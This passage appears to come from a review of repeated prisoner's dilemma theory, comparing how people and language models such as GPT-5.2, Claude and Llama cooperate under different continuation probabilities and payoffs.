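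The theorem also covers unequal arrangements. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. When δ is close to 1, the steady cooperator averages about 2 points a round and the other about 3.7. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain this arrangement. A player who tolerates regular exploitation may therefore be playing a best response.

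When δ is at least 0.5, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is irrational by the standard of equilibrium alone. Two language models that defect throughout a game with δ at 0.9 can expect 10 points each, when they could have had 30 by cooperating. But neither could have done better alone if the other was going to defect whatever happened.

If the player knows that its partner is using grim trigger, however, defecting is a plain mistake, even though "always defect" is part of an equilibrium with some other partner. At the same δ, always defecting earns an expected 14 points and cooperating earns 30. These totals match those from the ten-round game because the expected length is also ten rounds, but without a known last round, the player can't take the extra 2 points without risking punishment.

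Games with a known last round can also have a wide range of equilibrium outcomes if the players have small doubts about each other. Fudenberg and Maskin generalised the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. They showed that in a long enough game of known length, an arbitrarily small chance that a player is irrational can support roughly any outcome the folk theorem allows, given the right kind of irrationality. Cooperation between players who imitate tit-for-tat is only one case. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one might then argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the required irrationality is. For language models this is partly an empirical question, since researchers can measure which unusual strategies the models use.

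### Choosing between cooperation and defection

If theory permits both outcomes, players need some other reason to expect one of them. Cooperating is risky because the partner may defect. The most obvious criterion, that players will settle on whichever equilibrium is better for both, ignores this risk and favours cooperation as soon as δ passes 0.5.

It is also doubtful that players would carry out the punishments. Under grim trigger, the player who punishes also drops from 3 points a round to 1. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that such threats may be implausible if the players can renegotiate, since after a defection both would gain by agreeing to start again. A player who foresaw that agreement would have little to fear from defecting. One remedy is to make the punishment profitable for the punisher. For example, a player who has defected could be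 required to cooperate for one round while the partner defects, before both return to cooperation. The partner then collects 5 and has no reason to cut the punishment short. With the standard payoffs, this works when δ is at least 2/3, and the offender accepts the penalty because refusing only postpones it. A language model that cooperates after its own defection, while its partner is still retaliating, may be following a rule of this kind.

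Risk dominance deals with the danger of being wrong about the partner. Of two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one whose strategy does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either. To apply it here, let each player choose at the outset between grim trigger and always defecting. Their expected totals are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
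| Player plays grim trigger | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| Player always defects | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

Against a defector, grim trigger loses exactly 1 point, in the opening round. Against another grim-trigger player, it gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) compared with always defecting. If the two kinds of partner are equally likely, grim trigger is the better choice when the possible gain is at least as large as the possible loss:

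(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 0.6.

For any payoffs, cooperation is risk-dominant when δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S). Unlike the folk theorem's threshold, this one depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If S fell from 0 to −3, cooperation would still be an equilibrium for δ ≥ 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only for δ ≥ 0.75. An experiment that changes only S can therefore test whether a model's choices depend on the danger of being exploited or only on whether cooperation is possible in equilibrium.

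Partners needn't be split evenly, of course. Let p be the share who play grim trigger, with the rest always defecting. Cooperating at the start is worthwhile when p(4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p, so the smallest share that justifies it is

p* = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Expected rounds | Cooperating with grim trigger | Always defecting against grim trigger | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
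| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 6% |

If a partner must be either a conditional cooperator or someone who always defects, then at the folk theorem's threshold, a continuation probability of 0.5, a player who cooperates breaks even only if the partner is certain to be a conditional cooperator. At 0.8, a one-in-seven chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is enough to justify cooperating. Moderate doubts about the partner can therefore justify a language model's defection from the start at 0.55, but at 0.9 the same choice requires at least 94 per cent confidence that the partner will always defect.

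The restriction to two kinds of partner matters because adding partners who cooperate unconditionally makes defection more attractive. A player who cooperates with them earns 2 points less per round than one who defects. When δ is 0.9, grim trigger earns 16 points more than constant defection against another grim trigger player, 1 point less against a constant defector and 20 points less against an unconditional cooperator. Constant defection could therefore earn more than grim trigger in a population where most models cooperate unconditionally, even though hardly any of them defect.

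Several economists developed this way of choosing between equilibria. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) started from axioms that a selection rule should satisfy and derived a critical value of δ strictly above the usual one. They also found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette used the size of p* to treat risk dominance as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no test, and they discuss this approach and its rivals in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Human players do seem to need more than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2012) puts the point at which they predictably start to cooperate well above the grim-trigger threshold.

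p* also has an evolutionary interpretation. If successful strategies spread through a large population, the share of grim-trigger players grows towards 100 per cent when it starts above p* and shrinks towards zero when it starts below. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects that p* marks only the dividing line, not how strongly the population is drawn to each side. He simulated pairs of simple learning programs that choose moves by trial and error and remember one round. A measure that included the strength of both pulls predicted when these programs would learn to cooperate, and their cooperation rates correlated with those of people at above 0.8. Schaefer presents this as an exploratory finding without a theoretical derivation, and his programs are far simpler than language models. Still, the finding suggests that learning can fail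 to reach cooperation even when conditions are well past the point at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

Other evolutionary criteria give different results. Schaefer reports that Binmore and Samuelson found that evolution leads to cooperation among simple programs when complicated strategies are penalized. Volij found that only constant defection survives occasional random shocks. None of these criteria can serve as the definition of rational play. Risk dominance is the most useful of them for judging language models, because it depends only on the stakes and the player's beliefs about its partner, and an experimenter can ask a model for those beliefs. When a model plays against copies of itself, the experimenter can also check the beliefs by counting how often the copies cooperate conditionally.

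### When nobody states the length

These thresholds depend on δ, which many experiments on language models don't state, so the model has to estimate how long the game will last. If it assumes the game has the same chance of ending after each round, the thresholds can be restated as expected lengths. Cooperation is an equilibrium under grim trigger if the expected length is at least 2 rounds, risk-dominant at 2.5 and stable under tit-for-tat at 3. On almost any reading, a prompt that mentions "several rounds" implies an expected length above all three thresholds. A short horizon is therefore a weak justification for defecting from the start in such a game, though a low expectation that the partner will cooperate might still justify it.

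A player's reason to cooperate depends on how likely it thinks another round is at each point in the game, as well as on average. Suppose a player starts out treating every stopping probability as equally likely. After the game has continued ten times, the player should put the chance of another round at 11 in 12, so it has more reason to cooperate as the game goes on. A player that has read many papers about ten-round experiments might instead expect the game to end at round 10, and become less willing to cooperate as that round approaches. Both expectations are reasonable, but they imply opposite trends in cooperation.

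Uncertainty about a game's length doesn't block backward induction if the players know the maximum. Suppose both know a game will last between 7 and 15 rounds, with every length equally likely. The chance of another round is 8 in 9 after round 7 and still 1 in 2 after round 14, so δ stays at or above 0.5 until the final round. But both know that round 15 would be the last, so cooperation unravels from there back to round 1. The folk theorem doesn't apply here because it requires that another round always be possible.

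In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against one another and against copies of themselves. The models could exchange messages before each round. The first version of the paper reported that cooperation settled at about 70 per cent and counted this as a departure from rational play, because it took constant defection to be the only subgame-perfect outcome.

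The second version, retitled *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, withdrew that benchmark. Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the software and found that every game had in fact lasted exactly 15 rounds. The prompt had shown the models the current round number but not the maximum, so they could not reason backward from a known endpoint. The corrected version makes no equilibrium prediction about cooperation.

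The audit also changed the data, because the software had recorded a defection whenever a model returned an empty response. With those entries included, cooperation fell from 90 per cent in the first two rounds to 76 per cent in rounds 11 to 15. Without them, it fell only from about 95 to 90 per cent and was level from round 9 onwards, so most of the apparent slide towards defection came from how the software recorded empty responses. Level cooperation in the final rounds is also what one would expect from players who couldn't tell when the game would end, although an average over several models could hide a drop in one of them.

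One of the withdrawn results concerns reasoning models. The first version estimated how closely each model's choices tracked its payoffs, on a scale where zero means random play. In the prisoner's dilemma, only Kimi K2 scored noticeably above zero. It was also the only model in the group that the first version classed as reasoning step by step, so the first version suggested that explicit reasoning might help to sustain cooperation. But the software had filled in 78 per cent of Kimi K2's recorded moves as defections. The scale also treated every round as a separate game, in which defecting always earns more, so a model that mostly cooperates scores zero even if it has good reasons to cooperate, and a model that defects without considering later rounds appears strategic.

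Withdrawing the benchmark doesn't establish that the cooperative models played well, because that depends on whether their partners would have punished a defection. The first version mentioned runs of mutual defection that began with a single defection, which suggests that at least some partners retaliated. If the pattern holds among genuine responses, steady cooperation was probably close to the best play against those partners, and a model would have needed evidence that its partner wouldn't retaliate to justify defecting early.

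## Human play as a standard of comparison

Theory alone isn't enough to determine how to play a repeated dilemma, whether or not the players know which round is last. For decades, economists have studied how people play these games, and researchers who test language models often compare the models with those results. People respond to the incentives that matter in theory, but their average cooperation varies so much between experiments that saying a model cooperates less than humans means little without specifying which people it was compared with.

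### When people know the last round

People rarely defect from the start of a ten-round game. Selten and Stoecker (1986) and Andreoni and Miller (1993) each had people play a series of such games. Both pairs saw high cooperation in the first rounds and a decline towards the last, but their results differed on the effect of practice. In Selten and Stoecker's data, the final run of mutual defection started earlier as players gained experience, which they took as a sign that people were learning to reason backward. Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later as players gained experience.

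Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 people, and ran a new one, to find out why experiments on this game produce conflicting results. In most of the earlier treatments, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. First-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games. It was low in four-round games and fell further with practice, but in games of eight or ten rounds it rose with practice.

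Their explanation is that players learn two things at once. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating conditionally until a certain round and defecting from then on. They stop making stray early defections, so the first defection comes later on average. But once players use threshold strategies, they switch to defection slightly earlier from game to game, as one would expect if each gains by defecting just before the other. Either effect can be larger for a while, depending on the payoffs and the length of the game, so two experiments can seem to contradict each other even when their players are learning the same things.

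Embrey and colleagues point out that lengthening a repeated game makes cooperation worth more, while the loss from trusting a defector in round 1 stays the same. This gives people a reason to cooperate more in longer games even if they can reason back through all the rounds, which many researchers have assumed they can't. The experiment included two treatments that differed in length but had the same value of cooperation, measured by how common conditional cooperators must be among the partners for cooperating to be the better choice. First-round cooperation was similar in the two. Early cooperation in a ten-round game is therefore poor evidence that a player, whether a person or a language model, has failed to understand backward induction.

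Ordinary laboratory sessions are too short to show where the unravelling stops. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. The typical first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, then stabilised after about a week. About 40 per cent of the players were "resilient cooperators", who kept cooperating late into the game even when they lost a significant number of points by doing so. In the paper's learning model, a large enough minority of such players can halt the unravelling permanently, even if everyone else is maximising points.

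If resilient cooperators stop cooperating with people who defect on them, their 40 per cent share of the population is far more than the one in nineteen needed to justify opening a ten-round game with cooperation. A selfish player in that population should therefore cooperate for much of the game. The resilient cooperators' own behaviour is harder to explain, because it fits both a cooperative norm and simple concern for a partner's earnings, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

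### When the game may always continue

Early experiments with an indefinite horizon gave confusing results. Roth and Murnighan (1978) found that first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent as the continuation probability rose from about 0.1 to about 0.9. In their second experiment, in 1983, it rose from 18 per cent to 37 per cent at a probability of 0.5, then fell to 29 per cent as the probability increased further. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found serious flaws in both experiments. Participants played against the experimenter, who used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

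In Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, people played one another for money. Some games continued after each round with a fixed probability, and others had a fixed length equal to the expected length of the uncertain ones. First-round cooperation was higher in the games with an uncertain end, so a game's length alone does not explain why people cooperated. In the last round of a fixed-length game, cooperation was about as rare as in a single-round game. Overall, people cooperated 9 per cent of the time in single-round games and 38 per cent when the continuation probability was 3/4.

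He also used two similar sets of payoffs. T, R, P and S were 100, 65, 35 and 10 in the first game and 100, 75, 45 and 10 in the second. By the grim-trigger formula, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the first game only if δ is at least 0.54, and in the second if it is at least 0.45. At a δ of 0.5, both players cooperated in less than 3 per cent of rounds in the first game and almost 19 per cent in the second.

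Even 19 per cent is low for a game in which cooperation is an equilibrium, because cooperating is risky. With the second set of payoffs and a δ of 0.5, it is worthwhile only if at least seven in eight partners are conditional cooperators. With a δ of 0.75, about one in three is enough.

Practice widens these differences. In Dal Bó's fixed-length games, cooperation started above 20 per cent and fell as people learned to defect, while in some of the games of uncertain length they learned to cooperate. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* similarly reports that practice drives cooperation down to low levels when it can't be an equilibrium and sometimes raises it when it can. Even when cooperation is risk dominant, it doesn't always rise with practice.

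*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many experiments on these games and confirmed that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium. But that condition alone predicts human play poorly, so economists now usually predict cooperation from p*, the share of conditional cooperators needed to make cooperating worthwhile.

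People's cooperation tracks, at least roughly, the stakes, how long the game is expected to last and the risk of meeting a defector. A language model whose cooperation didn't change with any of these would differ from people in an important way, even if its average cooperation rate matched theirs.

### Which people, and how practised

Average cooperation rates vary much more between experiments than people's responses to incentives do. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs that Dal Bó describes, people cooperated 55 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner with a continuation probability of 0.9, and 6 per cent when they got a new partner every round. Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022) made much the same comparison over a hundred rounds and got 56 and 28.5 per cent. The rates for a fixed partner are almost the same, but the rates for changing partners differ by a factor of more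 than four. A model that cooperated 15 per cent of the time with changing partners would be cooperating more often than people did in the first experiment but less often than they did in the second.

Experience is the biggest problem in comparing human play with that of models. In a typical experiment, a model has no memory of earlier games, so the natural comparison is with a person's first game. Published human averages usually include later games, and how these affect the average depends on the design. In short games of known length, experienced players cooperate less than beginners. In ten-round games, they cooperate more, at least for a while, but after a few hundred games they defect earlier in each game than they did at first.

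The people in these experiments learned what their own partners tended to do by playing with them. A model arguably has plenty of experience too, since its training text includes descriptions of many such games, but a description doesn't give the same experience as losing money in a game. Before the first round, the model also has no observations of its own partners to go on.

Payment also affects the comparison. In one version of the game in Dal Bó's experiment, a player whose partner defected earned 12.5 cents more by defecting than by cooperating. A language model gets nothing for its points, so any reason it has to pursue them comes from its prompt or training. A person paid in cash may care about the partner and the experimenter's opinion as well as the money. When a model told only to maximise points defects more than such a person, the difference may come from their goals.

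### GPT-5.2 against people

The most useful direct comparison is *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people at two British universities each played seven games against either GPT-5.2, set to medium reasoning effort, or another participant. Participants knew that each game continued after every round with probability 0.8. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, and each point was worth 8 pence if the computer picked that game for payment. Everyone who faced the model knew it was an AI chatbot. The model had no memory of earlier games.

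The treatments differed in whether the players could chat before deciding. The table gives the people's cooperation rate in each and the estimated share of people using each of four strategies. (The remainder used win-stay, lose-shift or a two-round punishment.)

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before each game | GPT-5.2, chat before each round | Human partner, chat before each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
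| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| People's cooperation | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, whether or not it could chat. Without chat, people did so only 58 per cent of the time. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of the no-chat games, and the person defected first in all but a few of those games. The model then retaliated almost every time, for 2.4 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat best fitted its play without chat, with an estimated share of 90 per cent.

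This reasoning model hardly ever defected first. With these payoffs and this δ, opening with cooperation earns more on average than always defecting if at least about 27 per cent of partners are conditional cooperators. In the no-chat treatment, about half of the participants were conditional cooperators who played grim trigger or tit-for-tat, so the model did better on average by cooperating first.

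The participants who always defected did worse. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns an expected 105 points a game (£8.40), while steady cooperation earns 150 (£12). They couldn't have known in advance how GPT-5.2 would play, and people improved with practice. Both sides cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and 52 per cent in the last three. Still, using these people's cooperation rate as the standard of good play would include a costly mistake in that standard. A human average describes what people did, and showing that a model ought to do the same requires a separate argument.

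In the treatment where people chatted before every round, cooperation wasn't clearly more profitable than defection. If 40 per cent of those people would have cooperated unconditionally, a selfish player in the model's place would have earned about as much by always defecting as by playing tit-for-tat, on a rough calculation that ignores errors. The 40 per cent figure is shaky, though, because people who always cooperate, play tit-for-tat or play grim trigger all make the same moves until somebody defects. Only about one round in six in that treatment came after a defection and could help distinguish them.

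The same weakness affects one of Anwar and Georgalos's main conclusions, that people reciprocate with another person but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The drop in tit-for-tat is statistically clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.062). The partner also wasn't the only difference between the sessions. Those with a human partner took place at a different university from the AI sessions with chat and gave people 40 seconds to talk instead of 120.

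They also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats comes from the treatment with chat before every round, where 64 per cent of GPT-5.2's messages contained a threat, compared with under 2 per cent of people's. Most of the empty threats must therefore have come from the model, which often let defections pass after threatening to retaliate. This was more lenient than its play without chat, and would make it easier to exploit if people noticed.

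The study has no treatment in which two people play without chat, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 cooperates more than a person would in its place. An earlier experiment between people with the same payoffs and δ found only 26 per cent cooperation without communication, but its players saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong one time in ten, which makes cooperation riskier. The model also played every game with the same prompt. Still, the results count against a general claim that reasoning models defect where people would cooperate.

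### The same average from different strategies

Two players can cooperate equally often for different reasons. Anwar and Georgalos describe a comparison by Kasberger and colleagues (2026) between people and Q-learning programs that learn by trial and error which moves bring higher rewards. Changes in the continuation probability and the reward for cooperating shifted cooperation in the same direction in both groups. But people often used grim trigger, while the programs rarely did and instead sustained cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift or a cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. A test that measured only average cooperation, or even only its response to incentives, could miss this difference in strategy.

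Language models can also fail in the opposite way, by responding to nothing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with the human data of Montero-Porras and colleagues. The models were Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B, all much weaker than current leading systems. The prompt mentioned "many rounds" without giving a number, called the choices blue and yellow, and instructed the model to maximise its total points. It also described the model as a human decision-maker with a limited ability to compute optimal strategies.

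People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. No model reproduced this sharp drop. The closest was Gemma, which fell from 93 to 88 per cent. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Falcon stayed above 87 per cent. Llama and Phi cooperated more when told that their partners would change, with Phi rising from 28 to 50 per cent.

In the changing-partner condition, this cooperation lost points. The partner was a model without memory, so a player's choices could not affect its later moves. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating in a round earns exactly 1 point less than defecting, whatever the partner does. Qwen scored 300 over a hundred rounds and could have scored 400 by defecting throughout. It still earned nearly twice the human average of 157, because its partner was also cooperating. A higher score than people get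 therefore does not show better play when the partners are different.

These results are weak evidence about any particular model. Gao and Raffo ran each model once in each condition and did no statistical tests, so Phi's rise might not recur if the experiment were repeated. The contrast between Qwen's unvarying cooperation and the human response is too large to be due to chance, but it concerns only one small model from before the current generation.

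An older study shows how much the choice of partner can distort a comparison with humans. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play games of a hundred rounds against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The prompt asked for as many points as possible "in the long run". They concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people. But the human results came from earlier experiments with human partners, who could retaliate. Because the random opponents couldn't, always defecting was the best response in every game the models played.

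Fontana and colleagues also called Llama 3 exploitative because it cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with any opponent who sometimes defected. But an exploitative player would take advantage of an opponent who never defected, and Llama 3 almost always cooperated with one. Their own analysis matched its play to grim trigger, so the model seems better described as an unforgiving conditional cooperator.

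### Does reflection make people selfish?

Papers on reasoning models often draw on the claim that people cooperate by instinct and become selfish when they stop to think. The best-known source of this claim is *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), whose title Li and Shirado adapted for their study of language models. If the claim were true, reasoning models that contribute less than chat models would be following a human pattern.

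Rand, Greene and Nowak relied mainly on public goods games played once. People who decided quickly gave more than people who decided slowly. That correlation could have many causes, so they also made some participants decide within ten seconds and others wait at least ten seconds. Those under time pressure gave more. The researchers proposed that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits us in daily life, where we meet the same people again, and that reflection lets people notice that a single anonymous game is different.

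The effect of time pressure has not replicated well. Tinghög and colleagues (2013) failed to find it in five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) then coordinated a replication by 21 laboratories, which agreed on the procedure and analysis in advance. With all participants included, people under time pressure gave 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait.

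When the 21 laboratories counted only the people who had obeyed the time limits, as the original analysis did, those under time pressure gave about 10 points more. This is probably a selection effect. Many people fail to answer within ten seconds, and if they tend to be less generous than those who answer in time, excluding them raises the hurried group's average even if time pressure changes nobody's behavior.

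Later meta-analyses disagree about whether encouraging intuition increases cooperation. Rand (2016) pooled 67 studies that encouraged intuition in various ways and found more cooperation in games where defection always earns the player more, but no significant effect where cooperation might be in a player's own interest. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments and found a smaller overall effect, which was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion instead of reason.

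So the human evidence gives little support to findings that reasoning models cooperate less. The comparison was loose in any case, since a model that answers without written reasoning is not like a hurried person, and a ten-second delay is not much like reinforcement learning. Even if the original hypothesis is right, reflection should reduce cooperation mainly in single encounters. In a repeated game with a good chance of continuing, a selfish person who thinks harder may well find more reason to cooperate.

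## Whether models change their play when the incentives change

People cooperate more when a game is likely to continue and when they lose less if the other player defects. If language models defect because defection earns more, their play should change with these incentives and with the goal they are given. Two experiments test this in detail. Pal and colleagues asked five models how they would respond to each possible outcome of the previous round. Tewolde and colleagues had six mostly newer models play against one another.

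Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their prompts called the choices L and R, set the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0, defined the final reward as the total points from all rounds, and asked for one letter with no explanation. The models had no actual partner. Each prompt described a previous round and asked for the next move, and the researchers repeated each question 50 times. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds".

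| Model | Opening move | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Tit-for-tat with some forgiveness |

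Pal and colleagues could use each model's complete set of replies to calculate how it would score against any partner. The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose settings that make most of these models answer almost the same way every time, so 50 identical answers may be little more informative than one. The inferred strategy also depends on how much history the prompt contains. When the prompts described two previous rounds instead of one, Llama's replies no longer formed an equilibrium with a copy of itself, even in an almost endless game.

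### One round or many

Most of the models cooperate much less when the game is not repeated. In a control experiment, Pal and colleagues kept the payoffs the same but told the models that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had always cooperated in the first round of the repeated game, but here they always defected. Gemini's cooperation fell from 41 trials to 8. Llama still cooperated in all 50, giving up 1 or 2 points each time.

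GPT-4o cooperated in none of these 50 trials, but in other single-round experiments it cooperated in 95 of 100 trials (Li and Shirado) and about half the time in most of the games that Tewolde and colleagues used. All three groups gave it a dilemma in which defection dominates, so the differences must come from the wording, the settings or the version of the model. It would be unwise to measure the decline in newer models' cooperation from any one of these figures.

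Tewolde and colleagues told every model that its objective was to maximise its total points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns
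- the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 5 and whoever names the lower one gains at the other's expense

In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. That includes Gemini 3 Flash, whether or not it reasoned first, and the Qwen model, which isn't a reasoning model. This is evidence against the idea that newer models defect because they reason before answering. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train all modern models partly on reasoning written out by earlier models, so even those that answer directly have learned its conclusions.

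Models scored much higher when games were repeated. On a payoff scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average was 0.07 in single-round games and 0.587 when the same players met repeatedly with a continuation probability of 0.8. The repeated-game average varied widely by game. Calculated from the separate results, it was about 0.89 for the trust game, 0.77 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.36 for the traveller's dilemma and 0.33 for public goods. Reasoning again made little difference to Gemini, which scored 0.63 with it and 0.65 without.

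The models were told in their prompt that the other player would see their moves in later rounds and that this might influence its decisions, which is the main thing a myopic player overlooks. The experiment therefore shows that models can act on the value of future cooperation when it is pointed out to them, but not whether they would have noticed it themselves.

### How likely another round is

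Pal and colleagues also told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Claude played Forgiver at every value. Llama forgave some defections when told only that there would be "several rounds", but it played grim trigger, or very nearly, at all four probabilities. GPT-4o always cooperated in the first round, and how often it cooperated after mutual defection varied with no clear pattern.

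Gemini and GPT-5 did change their play as w rose. Gemini opened with cooperation less often. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation, but after exploiting its partner, it returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 trials when w was 0.01 and in only 9 when w was 0.5.

Pal and colleagues think these two models adapted most sensibly. Yet neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four values, while Llama's strategy, which never changed, was an equilibrium at all of them. The reason lies in how far each strategy lets a partner defect without being punished.

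In an endless game, a partner who always defects against Forgiver alternates between 5 points and 1, which averages the same 3 points a round as cooperating, so Forgiver just qualifies as a best response to a copy of itself. Once w is above zero, the defector comes out ahead, because each 5 arrives before the 1 that offsets it and the game may end in between. The defector's expected total is

(5 + δ)/(1 − δ²),

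compared with 3/(1 − δ) for cooperating, so defecting gains 2/(1 + δ) points over the whole game. Forgiver therefore still cooperates fully with a copy of itself, but it stops being an equilibrium strategy as soon as there is any chance that the game will end.

How much this matters depends on w. For the last column of the table, Pal and colleagues drew a million random strategies that depend only on the previous round and counted how many earned more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earns against itself.

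| w | Expected rounds | Cooperating with Forgiver | Always defecting against Forgiver | Random strategies that gain against Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 | 301.0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 31.1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 15 | 16.1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 7.3 | 100% |

When the game has a 0.01 chance of ending after each round, Forgiver's failure to deter defection matters little, since the defector gains only about one point in three hundred. At 0.5 the failure is serious. Even a partner who defects once and then accepts Forgiver's retaliation comes out ahead, because 5 points followed by 0 is better than 3 points followed by an even chance of another 3, which is worth 4.5 on average.

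Claude's failure to respond to w was a weakness. Llama didn't respond either, but it had no need to, because its grim trigger strategy remains an equilibrium strategy until the discount factor δ falls below 0.5. A flat response is therefore not always evidence that a model ignores its incentives.

A strategy can score well without being an equilibrium. Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 tournaments among the five inferred strategies, one for each version of the prompt that didn't push the models towards competition or generosity. Claude's strategy won 12, because the other models hardly ever exploited it. The margins in the baseline tournament were tiny, with Claude and GPT-5 both averaging 2.996 points a round. Four of the five models earned exactly 3 points a round with one another, so the ranking depended on how well each did against Gemini, which occasionally defected in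 the first round.

Tewolde and colleagues varied δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and again found little response. With 1 point a round for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, the models averaged 1.86 when δ was 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. The lack of response needn't be a failure, because all three values are above the thresholds at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium (0.5) and risk-dominant (two thirds) with these payoffs. A model that expects to meet mostly conditional cooperators should therefore cooperate at all three.

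A model that assigns a lower probability to its partner cooperating should, however, respond to the change in δ. If partners play either grim trigger or always defect, cooperating is worthwhile when the share playing grim trigger is at least (1 − δ)/δ. That threshold is 43 per cent when δ is 0.7 and 11 per cent when it is 0.9, so a model that put the share at 30 per cent should defect at 0.7 and cooperate at 0.9. The flat result could therefore come from models that assign a high probability to cooperation or from models that ignore δ. Testing them with δ at 0.3 would help to distinguish these explanations, because cooperation in every round would no longer be an equilibrium.

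Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that the models don't reason carefully about δ. In some of their games, each player met a new partner every round and could see what that partner had done recently. A higher δ should make cooperation easier to sustain, because a good record is useful for longer. But the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 when δ was 0.7 to 1.32 when it was 0.9, which is hard to explain as rational play. The trend was less clear in a version that also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

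According to Pal and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that mentioning even a tiny chance of termination made GPT-4, an older model, defect in every round. This reaction was far too strong, because with so small a chance of stopping, constant defection would forfeit most of the points available from a conditional cooperator. GPT-4's defection and Llama's switch to grim trigger suggest that some models react more to the mention of a stopping probability than to its size.

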